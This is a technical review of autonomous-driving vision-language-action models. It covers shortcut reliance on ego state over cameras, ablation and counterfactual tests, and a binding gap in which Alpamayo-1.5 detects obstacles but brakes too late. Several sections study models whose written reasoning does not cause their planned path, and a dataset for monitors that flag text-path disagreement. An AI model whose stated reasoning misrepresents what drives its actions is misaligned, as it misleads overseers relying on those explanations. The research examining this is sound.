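3. A separate decoder, the Inverse Kinematics Network, receives only the current and predicted features. It is a diffusion model, which starts from a random path and removes noise in 50 steps to produce six future positions.

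The language model and decoder train together on the loss

L = λ_state · E‖V_future − V̂_future‖² + λ_path · E‖T − T̂‖²

where the hats mark predictions and the λ values set the weight of each term. In practice, the second term measures how well the decoder predicts noise added to the recorded path.

The first term should make the image necessary. Cars with the same speed and command can be in very different surroundings, so a model that ignored its current image could not predict the future view well. Park and Shim argue that their model does use the image because its error per feature value (at most 0.022) is lower than the variance that would remain without the image (about 0.056). This is weak evidence, however, because they measured the variance before a learned projection of the features and the error after it, and the projection can change the scale.

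The restriction on the decoder may fail to close the remaining shortcut. Ego state and command do not enter the decoder directly, but they can still reach it through the language model, which receives both. Park and Shim argue formally that the decoder must rely on vision, but they overlook this route. The predicted view contains 540 × 896 values and the path only 12, so the language model could pass ego state or even a nearly finished path to the decoder with little increase in the first loss term.

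### Better scores and an unexpected ablation

On nuScenes, the model's average error was 0.06 m under the ST-P3 convention, compared with 0.35 m for OpenDriveVLA at the same size. Park and Shim also used NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a four-second path for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. They describe it as closed-loop, although the other traffic does not react to the car. Their model scored 92.2 out of 100 on NAVSIM's first version and 90.6 on its second. OpenDriveVLA with the same encoder, language model, data and training schedule scored 73.2 and 70.2.

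The nuScenes result needs replication. When Park and Shim grouped scenes by how well the model predicted the future view, the average path error in every group was between 0.55 and 0.72 m, roughly ten times the headline figure. They do not explain the difference. The headline result's error at three seconds is also only 0.10 m, which is surprisingly low given how much careful drivers' paths can differ in the same scene.

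Their ablations on nuScenes raise a more basic question about the design:

| Version of Park and Shim's model | Average error |
|---|---:|
| Full model | 0.06 m |
| Reconstructs the current view instead of predicting the future one | 0.07 m |
| Decoder with the same inputs but no diffusion | 0.16 m |
| Path taken directly from the language model's internal state | 0.31 m |

The design assumes that planning a path requires both a start view and an end view, but removing the end view raised the error by only 0.01 m. Without the end view, the decoder had the current view and a reconstruction of it. Still images from one moment don't show how fast a car is moving, so the decoder almost certainly got information about speed through the language model's output. The decoder in the full model can get it the same way.

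Predicting the future may still help on turns. In the quarter of scenes where it helped most, cars were turning about 47% faster than in the quarter where reconstructing the current view did best. But more accurate predictions of the future view were weakly correlated with less accurate paths. Park and Shim suggest that the decoder uses only a small part of the predicted view, which is plausible, but that part could also contain ego state.

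Taking the path directly from the language model caused the largest loss of accuracy, but this changed the type of decoder as well as its inputs. Removing diffusion while keeping the inputs the same also made a large difference. Isolating the effect of the restriction on ego state would require giving the same diffusion decoder direct access to ego state and the command, then testing whether it used the image less. The study did not include this control.

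They did retrain OpenDriveVLA without any visual input, which avoids the problem of removing images from a model that was trained with them. The retrained model had a lower average error than the original, 0.308 m against 0.347 m. This result strengthens Zhou and colleagues' evidence that OpenDriveVLA gains little from its cameras on nuScenes.

Park and Shim then compared the 30% of scenes where projecting the car's current motion worked best with the 30% where it worked worst ("VisionCritical"). Their model's error was 34% higher in the second group (0.066 m versus 0.049 m), while the original OpenDriveVLA's was 158% higher. They take this as evidence that their model makes better use of vision. But the blind model's error was only 95% higher, a smaller increase than the original's with cameras, so the comparison does not isolate the need for vision. Retraining their own model without images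 would have been more informative.

### Pasting a vehicle into the camera image

A conflict test by Park and Shim provides better evidence. They pasted a picture of a nearby vehicle into the front camera image of each nuScenes validation scene, left the ego state, command and past path unchanged, and measured how far the end of the planned three-second path moved.

| Model | Scenes in which the car slowed | Average change in distance travelled |
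|---|---:|---:|
| Impromptu VLA, 3 billion parameters | 38.8% | 0.00 m |
| OpenDriveVLA, 0.5 billion | 44.2% | −0.06 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, 10 billion | 54.5% | −0.12 m |
| Park and Shim's model, 0.5 billion | 63.8% | −1.04 m |

The image had a much larger effect on their model's path, and the position of the pasted vehicle mattered. A smaller vehicle on the road near the horizon shortened the path by 0.54 m on average, while the same picture in the sky lengthened it by 0.10 m. The vehicle on the road had the larger effect in 65.5% of scenes.

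The response was often inadequate for safe driving. At 6 m/s, a typical speed in these scenes, a car covers 18 m in three seconds, so shortening the path by 1 m requires only slight braking. When direction is ignored, the end of the path moved by 2.51 m on average, so some paths became considerably longer. Even the vehicle in the sky moved the end of the path by 1.04 m. Park and Shim do not report how often the planned path still hit the pasted vehicle.

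Park and Shim's test shows that their finished model responds to images, but not that the redesign is the reason. The other models differ from it in several ways, including their image encoders. OpenDriveVLA's encoder builds a top-down map of the scene and may not treat a flat picture pasted into one camera's image as a vehicle. Pasting vehicles into the images given to the ablated versions would have been a fairer comparison, but Park and Shim tested those versions only for accuracy.

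They also used GradCAM, a method that estimates which parts of an image affect a model's output. Vehicles and pedestrians accounted for 26.8% of the image's estimated influence in their model and 20.5% in OpenDriveVLA. These percentages don't measure how much the image affects the output overall, so a model that barely uses its camera could still score well.

### Separating scene features from ego state

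*Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents AdaptiveAD, a modified version of VAD that keeps ego state but delays combining it with scene information. VAD mixes ego state into its bird's-eye map before planning. AdaptiveAD has one branch that builds the map without ego state and another that uses ego state from the start. Each branch produces its own planning features, and a fusion module combines them into a path, using a summary of the scene to help decide how to weight them.

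Tang and colleagues repeated the false-speed test that Li and colleagues had run on VAD. They also ran it in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in a driving simulator, where a higher driving score is better.

| Speed given to the model | VAD, nuScenes error | AdaptiveAD, nuScenes error | VAD, driving score | AdaptiveAD, driving score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct | 0.61 m | 0.47 m | 44.35 | 49.47 |
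| Zero | 5.54 m | 4.08 m | 14.63 | 19.91 |
| Half the true speed | 3.05 m | 2.41 m | 41.22 | 45.81 |
| 1.5 times the true speed | 3.22 m | 2.74 m | 22.78 | 29.88 |
| 100 m/s | 14.93 m | 5.06 m | 6.14 | 9.42 |

AdaptiveAD did better in every row, but it started from a better score. A speed reading of zero multiplied its nuScenes error by about 8.7, compared with 9.1 for VAD. In closed-loop driving on Bench2Drive, the same false reading lowered each model's score by nearly 30 points. The impossible speed of 100 m/s affected AdaptiveAD much less than VAD on nuScenes, but not on Bench2Drive. Tang and colleagues conclude that their design greatly reduces reliance on ego state, but the results with more realistic false speeds support only a modest reduction on nuScenes and little or none on Bench2Drive.

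The ablations don't show that the separation improved accuracy either. Adding the second branch and the fusion module raised the nuScenes error from 0.57 m to 0.62 m, although the collision rate fell from 0.22% to 0.15%. Tang and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to motion blur that arises because the scene branch can no longer correct for the car's movement. The error fell to 0.47 m only after they added more training tasks and used the scene to guide the fusion from the start.

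One of those tasks trains the scene branch to imitate the map from the ego-state branch, which could reintroduce ego-state information. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the influence is too indirect to matter. They could have checked by giving the model false speeds before and after each addition, but they report this test only for the complete model. They also did not test the model with camera images removed or altered. Less reliance on speed would not by itself prove more reliance on vision, since the model receives other information about its own motion.

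Another remedy changes the training signal but keeps a standard architecture. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* uses what the model perceives to supervise its planned path, because human recordings are noisy and can encourage causal confusion. It reports a driving score of 78.08 on Bench2Drive, compared with 49.47 for AdaptiveAD. A high closed-loop score is harder to achieve without vision than a low nuScenes error, but the score does not measure how much the path depends on the image.

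### Visual guidance before planning

In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models What to See and Where to Look*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep ego state as an input and try to improve what the model learns from the image. Their system, DriveTeach-VLA, uses two models, the Prompter and the Planner, each with three billion parameters.

During the Prompter's training, an object detector draws boxes around vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights and other relevant objects in the camera image. One copy of the image encoder receives the image with boxes, while another receives the image without them and learns to produce similar features. The Prompter also learns to predict the car's future path as a series of points on the image. The Planner receives those points as text, together with the image and ego state, and predicts the path on the ground.

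DriveTeach-VLA scored 90.4 on the first version of NAVSIM. Without the points, but with the same reinforcement learning, it scored 89.1. Without reinforcement learning, it scored 87.1 with the box training and 86.4 with conventional training on questions about traffic scenes. Before reinforcement learning, running its two models took 3.03 seconds per plan on an H100 processor, compared with 1.14 seconds for the Prompter alone.

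The guidance could create a new shortcut. During training, the Planner receives points from the path the human driver took. Yang and colleagues show that, on flat ground with a known camera position, such points can be converted exactly into positions on the road. The Planner could therefore learn to convert the text coordinates into a path and largely ignore the image. The Prompter would still need the image to produce the points, unless it relied on the ego state it also receives.

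When Yang and colleagues replaced the Prompter's predicted points with the true ones at test time, the score rose only from 90.4 to 90.8. They take this as evidence that the predictions are accurate enough. Scores fell gradually as the predictions got worse, but scenes with poor predictions may also be harder to drive in. Neither result shows whether the Planner would use the image to reject bad guidance. Giving it points that lead into a visible obstacle would test this, and altering the image while holding ego state fixed would test whether the Prompter relies on the image. The main experiments include neither test.

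Yang and colleagues show that the Planner pays more attention to important objects than a model without the box training and guidance does. However, they measured this on scenes from the training set, using boxes from the same detector that supplied the training boxes. Attention also shows only where a model takes information from, and the path may change very little in response to that information.

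## Driving models whose written reasoning does not steer the car

Some driving models write a short explanation before they plan a path, for example that they will slow down because a cyclist is ahead. Engineers hope this step will improve the plan, because writing out intermediate steps (chain-of-thought reasoning) helps language models with other tasks. They also hope the explanations will let people check and trust the car's decisions. Both hopes assume that the text influences the plan.

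*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process in two steps. The model first generates reasoning *c* from its inputs *x*, which include the camera images and the car's recent motion. It then generates a path from both *c* and *x*. The text can therefore affect the path, but the model can also plan from *x* alone. Since *c* comes from *x*, it adds no new information about the road, although it may put existing information in a more useful form. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes other designs that produce text and path in parallel, in which the path does not depend on the text.

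### Training with and without written reasoning

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models on the same data with different parts removed. Their dataset, DriveMind, has about 50,000 examples from nuPlan, a large collection of real driving recordings. Each example contains images from eight cameras and three text inputs, which they call priors: the ego state, the car's recent history and its navigation goal. The model learns to write a passage of reasoning and then predict the path the human driver took over the next three seconds.

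GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for these examples. It was given an annotated scene and the human driver's future path, and told to explain the driving decision without revealing that it had access to the outcome. The training text is therefore an after-the-fact explanation, and it may contain hints about the path that a model won't have on the road.

Song and colleagues trained several versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters, and tested them on 14 types of nuPlan scenario. The scores below run from 0 to 100. In the closed-loop test, other traffic did not react to the car.

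| Training inputs and output | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Average error | Collision rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All inputs, with reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 | 0.33 m | 2.15% |
| All inputs, no reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 | 0.33 m | 2.55% |
| No images, no reasoning | 92.92 | 92.54 | 0.32 m | 2.45% |
| No history, with reasoning | 82.82 | 87.93 | 0.78 m | 5.09% |
| No history or ego state, with reasoning | 57.70 | 81.32 | 2.04 m | 5.27% |
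| No priors, with reasoning | 54.56 | 79.19 | 2.26 m | 6.58% |

Removing the reasoning from training, or both the reasoning and the images, barely changed the scores, but removing the priors lowered the open-loop score by 38 points. Even in hard scenarios such as turns and lane changes, the model without images matched the full one (91.53 against 91.31, open-loop).

These results extend the nuScenes findings to another dataset, but reasoning has little room to help on a benchmark that a blind model can solve. A better test would compare two models without priors, one trained with reasoning and one without. Song and colleagues trained only the one with reasoning. Their results show only that reasoning is unnecessary when the priors nearly determine the path.

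They also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for accurate positions and speeds and for writing its reasoning in the required format. The open-loop score stayed at about 92. This is a weak test of whether reinforcement learning can connect reasoning to planning, because none of the rewards depended on whether the path agreed with the text.

### Changing the inputs of a finished model

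While a finished model was running, Song and colleagues also replaced the driving decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one from another scenario. They kept the images the same and let the model go on to generate its path. The scores barely changed, at 92.39 open-loop and 92.17 closed-loop. Replacing the images with a contradictory scene had just as little effect.

The test may have missed some of the reasoning's influence, because the rest of the original reasoning stayed in place and the open-loop score is coarse. Over three seconds, nuPlan counts a predicted path as a miss only if some point on it is more than 6 m from the human path. Song and colleagues do not report how far the model's path moved after the swap.

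Changing the priors gave clearer evidence of a disconnect between the written reasoning and the planned path. Song and colleagues mirrored the car's past path from left to right, leaving the car's current state and the images unchanged. The model they had trained with reinforcement learning then planned to turn the opposite way, while its text still described the correct turn. They found this contradiction in every output they inspected, but don't say how many they inspected. In another test, they added a false sideways speed equal to 10% of the car's speed. The end of the planned path moved by 5.89 m on average, about twice as far as the false speed alone would have carried the car.

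Rewarding more accurate reasoning did not solve this. Song and colleagues trained another version with a reward for mentioning relevant traffic lights, signs and road users. It learned to mention most of them, but the same false sideways speed still moved the end of its path by 5.77 m.

### Attention and the decoupling hypothesis

Song and colleagues then measured how the model distributed its attention while generating a path. In the final layer, 27.0% went to the priors, 19.4% to the reasoning and 1.8% to the images, with most of the rest going to other text. They take this as evidence that planning relies mainly on priors. But in the shallow and middle layers they measured, the reasoning received more attention than the priors. As with DriveTeach-VLA, attention is weaker evidence than tests with altered inputs.

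From these results they propose the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, which holds that training teaches a model to produce reasoning and a plan side by side, with the plan coming mostly from the priors. Under this hypothesis, the reasoning is a by-product that may sound convincing but does not cause the plan.

Learning to write reasoning and plan at the same time might itself have caused the separation between the two. To check, Song and colleagues trained a model in two stages, first to write reasoning and then to plan from the inputs and its own reasoning. Its open-loop score was 91.64, while a version without priors scored 49.61, so the two-stage model still depended heavily on priors. The experiment does not measure what the reasoning contributed, because Song and colleagues did not train a matching version without it.

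### Hypothetical questions in CausalDriveBench

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether driving models understand what causes a car's behaviour. It labelled objects in nuScenes scenes by their effect on the car. For example, a green light is a reason to proceed, a pedestrian beside the crossing could become a reason to stop, and a car parked at the roadside is irrelevant.

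Their 7,285 questions cover these causes and hypothetical changes, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. They also made 1,000 reference paths for altered scenes to check each model's planned path as well as its answer. They tested ten driving models and three general-purpose vision-language models. The general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2 did best, answering 70.6% of questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for random guessing.

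Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions barely correlated with accuracy in predicting ordinary driving paths (r = −0.1). Chembu and colleagues take this as evidence that language and planning are separate, but a correlation across models can't show whether any one model's text affects its path. Even if every model followed its own reasoning, differences in training and answer format could hide the relationship.

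The planned paths are more direct evidence. When the question described an altered scene, Orion's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases, RecogDrive's in 89.0% and SimLingo's in 80.4%. Alpamayo-1.5's path stayed the same less often, in 34.0% of cases, and WiseAD's in 17.5%. WiseAD's path changed appropriately in 48.7% of cases.

These results don't isolate the influence of a model's own reasoning. The altered scene appeared only in the question, while the cameras still showed the original one. A model that drives through a green light when the question describes a red one may be sensibly relying on its cameras over the text.

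### Contradictory rationales in one scene

Chembu and colleagues tested the influence of reasoning more directly by replacing the model's own text. They used one scene, in which the car accelerates straight through a green light, and wrote five false rationales for it:

- a pedestrian is approaching the crossing, so the car should be cautious
- the light has turned red, so the car should brake immediately
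- the car should accelerate through the junction
- the car should turn left
- the car should turn right

If the text steered the car, these rationales should have produced five clearly different paths. Chembu and colleagues repeated the test after masking the images, the ego history or both. They judged the results from plots and did not report distances.

| Inputs available besides the false rationale | Effect on OpenREAD's path | Effect on Alpamayo-1.5's path |
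|---|---|---|
| Images and ego history | None | None |
| Images only | None | None |
| Ego history only | Some | None |
| Neither | Strong | None |

They summarise the paths as nearly identical whenever vision or ego history is available. This holds for Alpamayo-1.5, but OpenREAD's path changed somewhat with the rationale when it had only ego history. The rationales also didn't affect the paths of the two general-purpose models they tested, Qwen3-VL and Cosmos-Reason2, when those models had images. Without images, both produced unusable paths.

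Removing the reasoning altogether had a similarly small effect. With images and ego history available, Alpamayo-1.5's path did not noticeably change and OpenREAD's changed only a little. Chembu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is decorative, though their main text limits this to the four models and one scene they tested.

### Alpamayo-1.5 responds to its text in larger tests

Manalu and colleagues edited the reasoning of four finished models, including Alpamayo-1.5. Any change of wording might disturb a path slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

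effect of an edit = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

D is the average distance between the paths that the model plans with the two texts. For comparison, the researchers measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. They tested ORION on 799 nuScenes scenes. The results below for the other models come from 349 events in another collection of real driving.

| Model | Text deleted | Text replaced with filler | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
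|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AutoVLA | 0.667 m | 0.440 m | 0.261 m | 2.58 m |
| ORION | 0.178 m | 0.194 m | −0.018 m | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 m | 0.027 m | 0.483 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 m | 0.098 m | 0.639 m | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA and ORION responded more to the absence of normal text than to a changed decision, while Alpamayo-1.5 responded more to a changed decision. Rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's decision moved its path 0.64 m more than a paraphrase did, which is about a fifth of the effect of blanking its cameras. Two other ways of contradicting its decision had effects of 0.48 and 0.60 m.

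In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) also found that Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the meaning of its text. On an empty simulated road, they repeatedly inserted reasoning that called for braking because of a car. After 5.9 seconds, the model had travelled 20.1 m less than with its own reasoning. They warn that the effect may be smaller in real driving, because the simulator's images differ from the model's training images and probably weaken its use of vision.

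Nguyen and colleagues found that ORION's planned path depended on the words in its reasoning but not on their meaning. Reasoning that had shortened the path by 0.44 m still shortened it by 0.43 m after they shuffled its words into nonsense. Repeating the single word "depicts" shortened the path by 0.85 m.

The size of the effect may explain part of the disagreement about Alpamayo-1.5. An average shift of about half a metre could be hard to see in a plot, and Chembu and colleagues tested only one scene. It is harder to explain why the false rationales had no apparent effect even without images or ego history. The new text may never have reached the part of the model that generates the path. As *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) explains, that part uses internal values that the language model stores while writing, so researchers must recompute them after changing the text.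 Nguyen and colleagues did this, but Chembu and colleagues do not mention doing so. The next section covers tests in which Cercola and colleagues also swapped this model's reasoning.

### Two explanations for text that does not affect the path

If changing the text leaves the path the same, the text may describe the path without influencing it. The model would then write the text first but work out both separately from the same inputs. The text may also have helped during training. Learning to describe hazards could have improved the model's internal representation of the road, even if the finished model no longer needs the words to plan.

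Swapping or deleting the reasoning text in a trained model can't show which of these explanations is right, because the driving would change little under either one. Researchers would need to train two otherwise identical models, one with written reasoning and one without, then have both plan without writing any reasoning. If the first drove better, the reasoning must have helped during training.

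Song and colleagues came close to running this test. Their model trained with reasoning scored no better than the one trained without it, even though it also wrote reasoning when evaluated. This is evidence against a training benefit on nuPlan, but a benefit could still appear on a benchmark where the priors reveal less. Chembu and colleagues, and Manalu and colleagues, tested only finished models, so their interventions cannot show whether training with reasoning helps.

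Neither explanation fits Alpamayo-1.5 in Manalu and colleagues' tests. Deleting its written reasoning changed the path no more than paraphrasing it did, but contradictory text changed the path more. The model may not need its reasoning, but the reasoning can still mislead it. In an example from *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, the text calls for a lane change that the scene does not allow, and the model follows the text away from the recorded path. Making the path depend more on the text improves safety only if the text is usually right.

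Agreement between text and path does not show that one caused the other. On nuScenes scenes, AutoVLA's path ended on the side named in its text in 187 of 202 cases, although changing the stated decision had little effect on the path. Alpamayo-1.5's path responded more to edits but ended on the named side in only 71 of 155 cases. That count may understate Alpamayo-1.5's agreement, because its text includes small nudges around obstacles, and a bend in the road can put the end of the path on the other side. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) provides 150 pairs of text and path from Alpamayo-1.5 for testing monitors that look for disagreement. Such a monitor could catch a contradiction but could not show that the text caused the path.

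### Why vision matters in some tests and not in others

Chembu and colleagues found that images strongly influenced both driving models. With the reasoning removed, masking the images caused large errors even when ego history was available, while masking the ego history instead caused smaller errors. This seems to conflict with the results of Song and colleagues' blind model and with the small open-loop effect of removing images from Impromptu VLA.

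Part of the explanation is that the models themselves differ. Impromptu VLA's average errors on nuScenes with and without images add up to 0.644 m, so the paths it planned in the two conditions cannot have been further apart than that on average. Blanking the cameras moved ORION's path by 2.41 m, also on nuScenes. Some of this gap may come from differences in how far ahead the models plan, since a small change in speed or direction shifts the car's position more as time passes.

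The measurements differ too. Song and colleagues reported benchmark scores for their image swap, while Manalu and colleagues measured how far the path moved. A path can move without changing the score much, especially when the score allows errors of several metres.

Song and colleagues trained their blind model without images, while Chembu and colleagues masked images in models that were already trained. In the cases with large errors, Chembu and colleagues had also removed the reasoning, so some of those errors may come from the unfamiliar combination of inputs. Their scene also contained no obstacle, so the strong effect of vision does not show that either model would use its cameras to brake for one.

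## A driving model that detects the obstacle and does not brake in time

A driving model may change its path a lot when its cameras go dark and still fail to brake for an obstacle in its lane. Cercola and colleagues studied this failure in Alpamayo-1.5, one of the models in the previous section. The model's planned paths often ran into a stationary obstacle, even though a decoder could detect the obstacle from the model's internal activations. The researchers call this a perception-action binding gap.

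To show that such a gap exists, they test the three explanations for a failure that the first section introduced. A decoder shows whether the visual features contain the hazard before they mix with the ego state (availability). Imposing a stopping constraint directly shows whether the path generator can produce a safe plan (action-side sufficiency). Changing only the hazard shows whether it has enough action authority. In a binding gap, only the authority is missing. They write the authority of a hazard *h*, for a car with ego history *e*, as

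Δ_h(e) = D(q(z(o₁, e)), q(z(o₀, e)))

Here o₁ and o₀ are what the model observes with and without the hazard, *z* is the combined representation that the path generator receives, *q* is the resulting distribution of paths, and *D* measures how far apart two distributions are.

### How Alpamayo-1.5 produces a path

Alpamayo-1.5 combines a vision-language model of 8.2 billion parameters with an action expert of 2.3 billion. By default, it receives four frames from each of four cameras and the car's last 16 positions, recorded ten times a second (NVIDIA, *Alpamayo-1.5-10B*, 2026). It writes its reasoning and then generates a path for the next 6.4 seconds. Each layer of the action expert can read the values that the matching layer of the language model stored for the images, past positions, prompt and written reasoning (*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, 2026). Information about an obstacle can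 therefore reach the path through either the image features or the text.

The action expert outputs an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second, which a fixed formula converts into positions. For speed, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on the preceding model, gives

v_{i+1} = v_i + 0.1 · a_i

with speed in metres per second and acceleration in metres per second squared. The calculation starts from the car's current speed, so an acceleration of zero means continuing at that speed. This keeps the paths physically drivable, but to stop, the model has to output the right amount of braking early enough.

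### Matched scenes with and without an obstacle

Cercola and colleagues built pairs of scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator. Both scenes in a pair had the same site, rendering, camera views and ego history, and differed only in whether a stationary obstacle stood in the lane. The obstacles were of six kinds and stood 8 to 30 m away. There were 144 scenes with an obstacle and 24 without from six sites, and another 91 with and 12 without from six new sites with a different layout and appearance.

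The model planned six paths for each scene. The researchers counted a footprint intrusion whenever the area the car would sweep overlapped the obstacle. This happened in 58.1% of paths at the original sites and 65.0% at the new ones.

They then trained a linear decoder on the model's visual features to separate scenes with an obstacle from empty ones. Its AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen obstacle scene higher than a randomly chosen empty one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The decoder reached 0.998, yet the model's plans intruded in every obstacle scene at 8 to 12 m.

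The model did respond to these nearby obstacles. Most of its paths at 8 m braked almost to a stop, but too late to avoid contact. Some of those contacts were probably unavoidable, because the 8 m is measured from the moving car's rear axle to the centre of the obstacle. If the obstacle were a stopped car with its bumper 2 m from its centre, and the moving car's front were 4 m ahead of its rear axle, only 2 m of road would remain between them.

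When the researchers later supplied the exact position of the obstacle and forced the model to brake, 14.5% of paths at the original sites still intruded. All of them were at 8 m, where a car or truck left no room to stop. About a quarter of the original 58.1% is therefore poor evidence of a binding gap. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), another test that inserts objects into a car's path, separates out such cases by marking a collision as unavoidable if constant braking of up to 8 m/s² would not prevent it. Unavoidable collisions made up 22% and 28% of the samples in its two datasets at the shortest warning time, half a second, and none at longer ones.

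The AUC of 0.998 measures only how well a decoder distinguishes an object from an empty road in the matched scenes. To know when to stop, a driver must also know that the object is stationary and in the way. When Cercola and colleagues trained decoders on images from a second simulator, the decoders distinguished vehicles from empty road more readily than stopped, blocking vehicles from moving ones ahead. The model may therefore have detected some obstacles without clearly representing that they were stationary, in which case part of the failure would be one of perception.

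### Closed-loop tests with a stopped vehicle

A late response in a single plan might not matter if the model corrected it while driving. To test this, Cercola and colleagues used AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives and lets the model control the car within them. They placed a stationary reconstructed vehicle in the lane 40 m ahead and compared each drive with a drive through the same scene without that vehicle.

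Across 24 pairs of drives, adding the vehicle raised front collisions from about one in four drives to about four in five, an increase of 54.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 33.3 to 75.0). The model drove 18 of the scenes cleanly without the added vehicle, but hit something in 13 of those when the vehicle was present. With the vehicle 8 to 24 m away, gentle braking at 0.35 to 1.4 m/s² would have been enough to stop in time.

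A vehicle pasted into a reconstructed street may look wrong, so the researchers ran a second test with lead vehicles already in the recordings. They ran each scene once with the lead vehicle continuing as recorded, as a control, and once with it stopping at a point on its recorded path. The car never hit the lead vehicle in the control drives, but it hit the stopped vehicle in 42.1% of the 38 scenes. Avoiding the stopped vehicle required braking in 24 scenes. In those scenes, the model slowed by about 2 m/s compared with the control drive but still hit the vehicle in 13.

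These percentages imply three further contacts in the 14 scenes that the researchers classed as not requiring braking. In those scenes, the control drive either passed clear of the place where the vehicle stopped or never reached it. The model's reaction to the stopped vehicle may have caused these contacts, or they may be due to variation between runs.

Nguyen and colleagues got a very different result from the same model. In their CARLA scenarios, Alpamayo-1.5 stopped for a stationary car in its lane in every unmodified trial, and it tended to slow to a crawl well before reaching the car. They ran only four trials per condition, with the obstacles on a single straight road, and the model's car began cruising 60 m before the stopped vehicle. In Cercola and colleagues' matched scenes, the model instead received the history of a car that was already moving, with the obstacle 8 to 30 m away.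 It might not have reached that situation if it had been driving from the start.

That difference does not explain the AlpaSim crashes, in which the model controlled the approach. The CARLA images may have made the model unusually cautious. On an empty suburban road in that simulator, it got stuck in all four trials, and its reasoning included references to speed bumps and animals that were not there. Whatever the reason, the model can brake for a stopped car without help, and how often it fails depends heavily on the test.

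### What determines the planned speed

Cercola and colleagues ran the removal test on 120 recorded clips of driving at moderate speed. Removing the ego history moved the path along the road roughly ten times as far as blanking the cameras did. Removing only the turning rate, or swapping the written reasoning, had even less effect than blanking the cameras. The gap between ego history and vision was much smaller for sideways movement, so the cameras mattered much more for steering than for speed. On another 120 clips, which NVIDIA had flagged as unusual events such as roadworks and dense pedestrian traffic, removing the ego history moved the path along the road about 12 times as far as blanking the cameras did.

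The ratio makes the fault look larger than it is. A model should rely heavily on a car's speed to predict how far it will travel in 6.4 seconds. At 10 m/s the car will cover 64 m, so a model that has lost its speed reading could easily be wrong by tens of metres. The formula that converts accelerations into positions also needs a starting speed, so removing the history could have shifted the path even if the action expert had output the same accelerations. The researchers do not say what starting speed they used.

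They also examined the 273 recorded moments with a stationary object ahead. The distance the model planned to travel correlated strongly with the car's speed (0.645) but had almost no correlation with the distance to the object (0.009). They interpret this as the same imbalance in real driving. But none of these objects required braking, so even a very good driver would have had little reason to plan around their distance. The closed-loop collisions are much better evidence that the hazard has too little influence on the model's plan, because in those cases the car should have stopped.

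### Reasoning that calls for a stop

Of all the channels tested, the written reasoning had the smallest effect on movement along the road. This roughly agrees with Manalu and colleagues, who found that contradicting the model's decision moved its path about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. Swapping the reasoning text may have been a weak test, because if the replacement text came from other ordinary clips, much of it would have called for the same action as the original.

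In a second test, Cercola and colleagues placed a stopped vehicle 8 m ahead in CARLA, first facing along the lane and then turned across it. The share of reasoning passages with an instruction to stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned travel distance changed by only 0.41 m. NVIDIA had tried to prevent this kind of mismatch in the preceding model by using reinforcement learning to reward paths that matched the reasoning. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that this improved consistency by 37%.

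The small change has other possible causes, though. In most plans at 8 m, the car already braked almost to a stop, which left little room for the text to shorten them. The change was also an increase, possibly because a car standing across the lane takes up less of the lane's length, so its near side is further away and the moving car can safely travel slightly further. The researchers note that turning the vehicle changes the image as well as the text, and they treat the result only as supporting evidence.

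The model's reasoning rarely called for a stop (10.4%) when a stationary vehicle was 8 m ahead and facing along the lane. The model may have treated the vehicle as traffic it was following. In that case, the text and the path contained the same mistake, so a stronger link between them would not have helped.

### Adding a stopping constraint while the model generates a path

Can the path generator produce a safe stop at all? To test this, Cercola and colleagues intervened in the way the action expert builds a path, which is called flow matching. During training, the method mixes random noise x₀ with a recorded driving sequence x₁:

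x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁

The value *t* runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded sequence). The network learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the recording, given the mixture, *t* and the driving inputs. To plan, it starts from fresh noise and takes a series of small steps in the direction it predicts. *GuidedWAM* (2026) defines the method the same way, but with time reversed, and adds guidance to three other driving models.

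The researchers left the network's weights alone and added a correction to each step:

x_{k+1} = x_k + Δt · v_θ(x_k, t_k; c) − η_k · ∇E(x_k; s)

The middle term is the ordinary step, where v_θ is the predicted direction and *c* is the model's inputs. *E* is an energy, a number that grows as the path violates a stopping constraint *s*. Its gradient ∇E points in the direction that raises *E* fastest, so subtracting it moves the path towards satisfying *s*. The strength of this correction, η_k = η₀ sin(πt_k), is zero at the start and end of generation and greatest in the middle.

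The energy has three parts:

E = g · ⟨w_τ [sp(v_τ − v_target)² + sp(−v_τ)²]⟩ + g · λ_r · ⟨w_τ · sp(r_τ − d_safe)²⟩ + λ_j · ⟨(Δa_τ)²⟩

The angle brackets mean an average over the points τ on the path. At each point, v_τ is the planned speed, r_τ the distance travelled and Δa_τ the change in acceleration. The function sp is close to zero for negative inputs and close to the input for positive ones. The weights w_τ are larger near the end of the path, λ_r and λ_j balance the terms, and *g* switches the constraint on or off.

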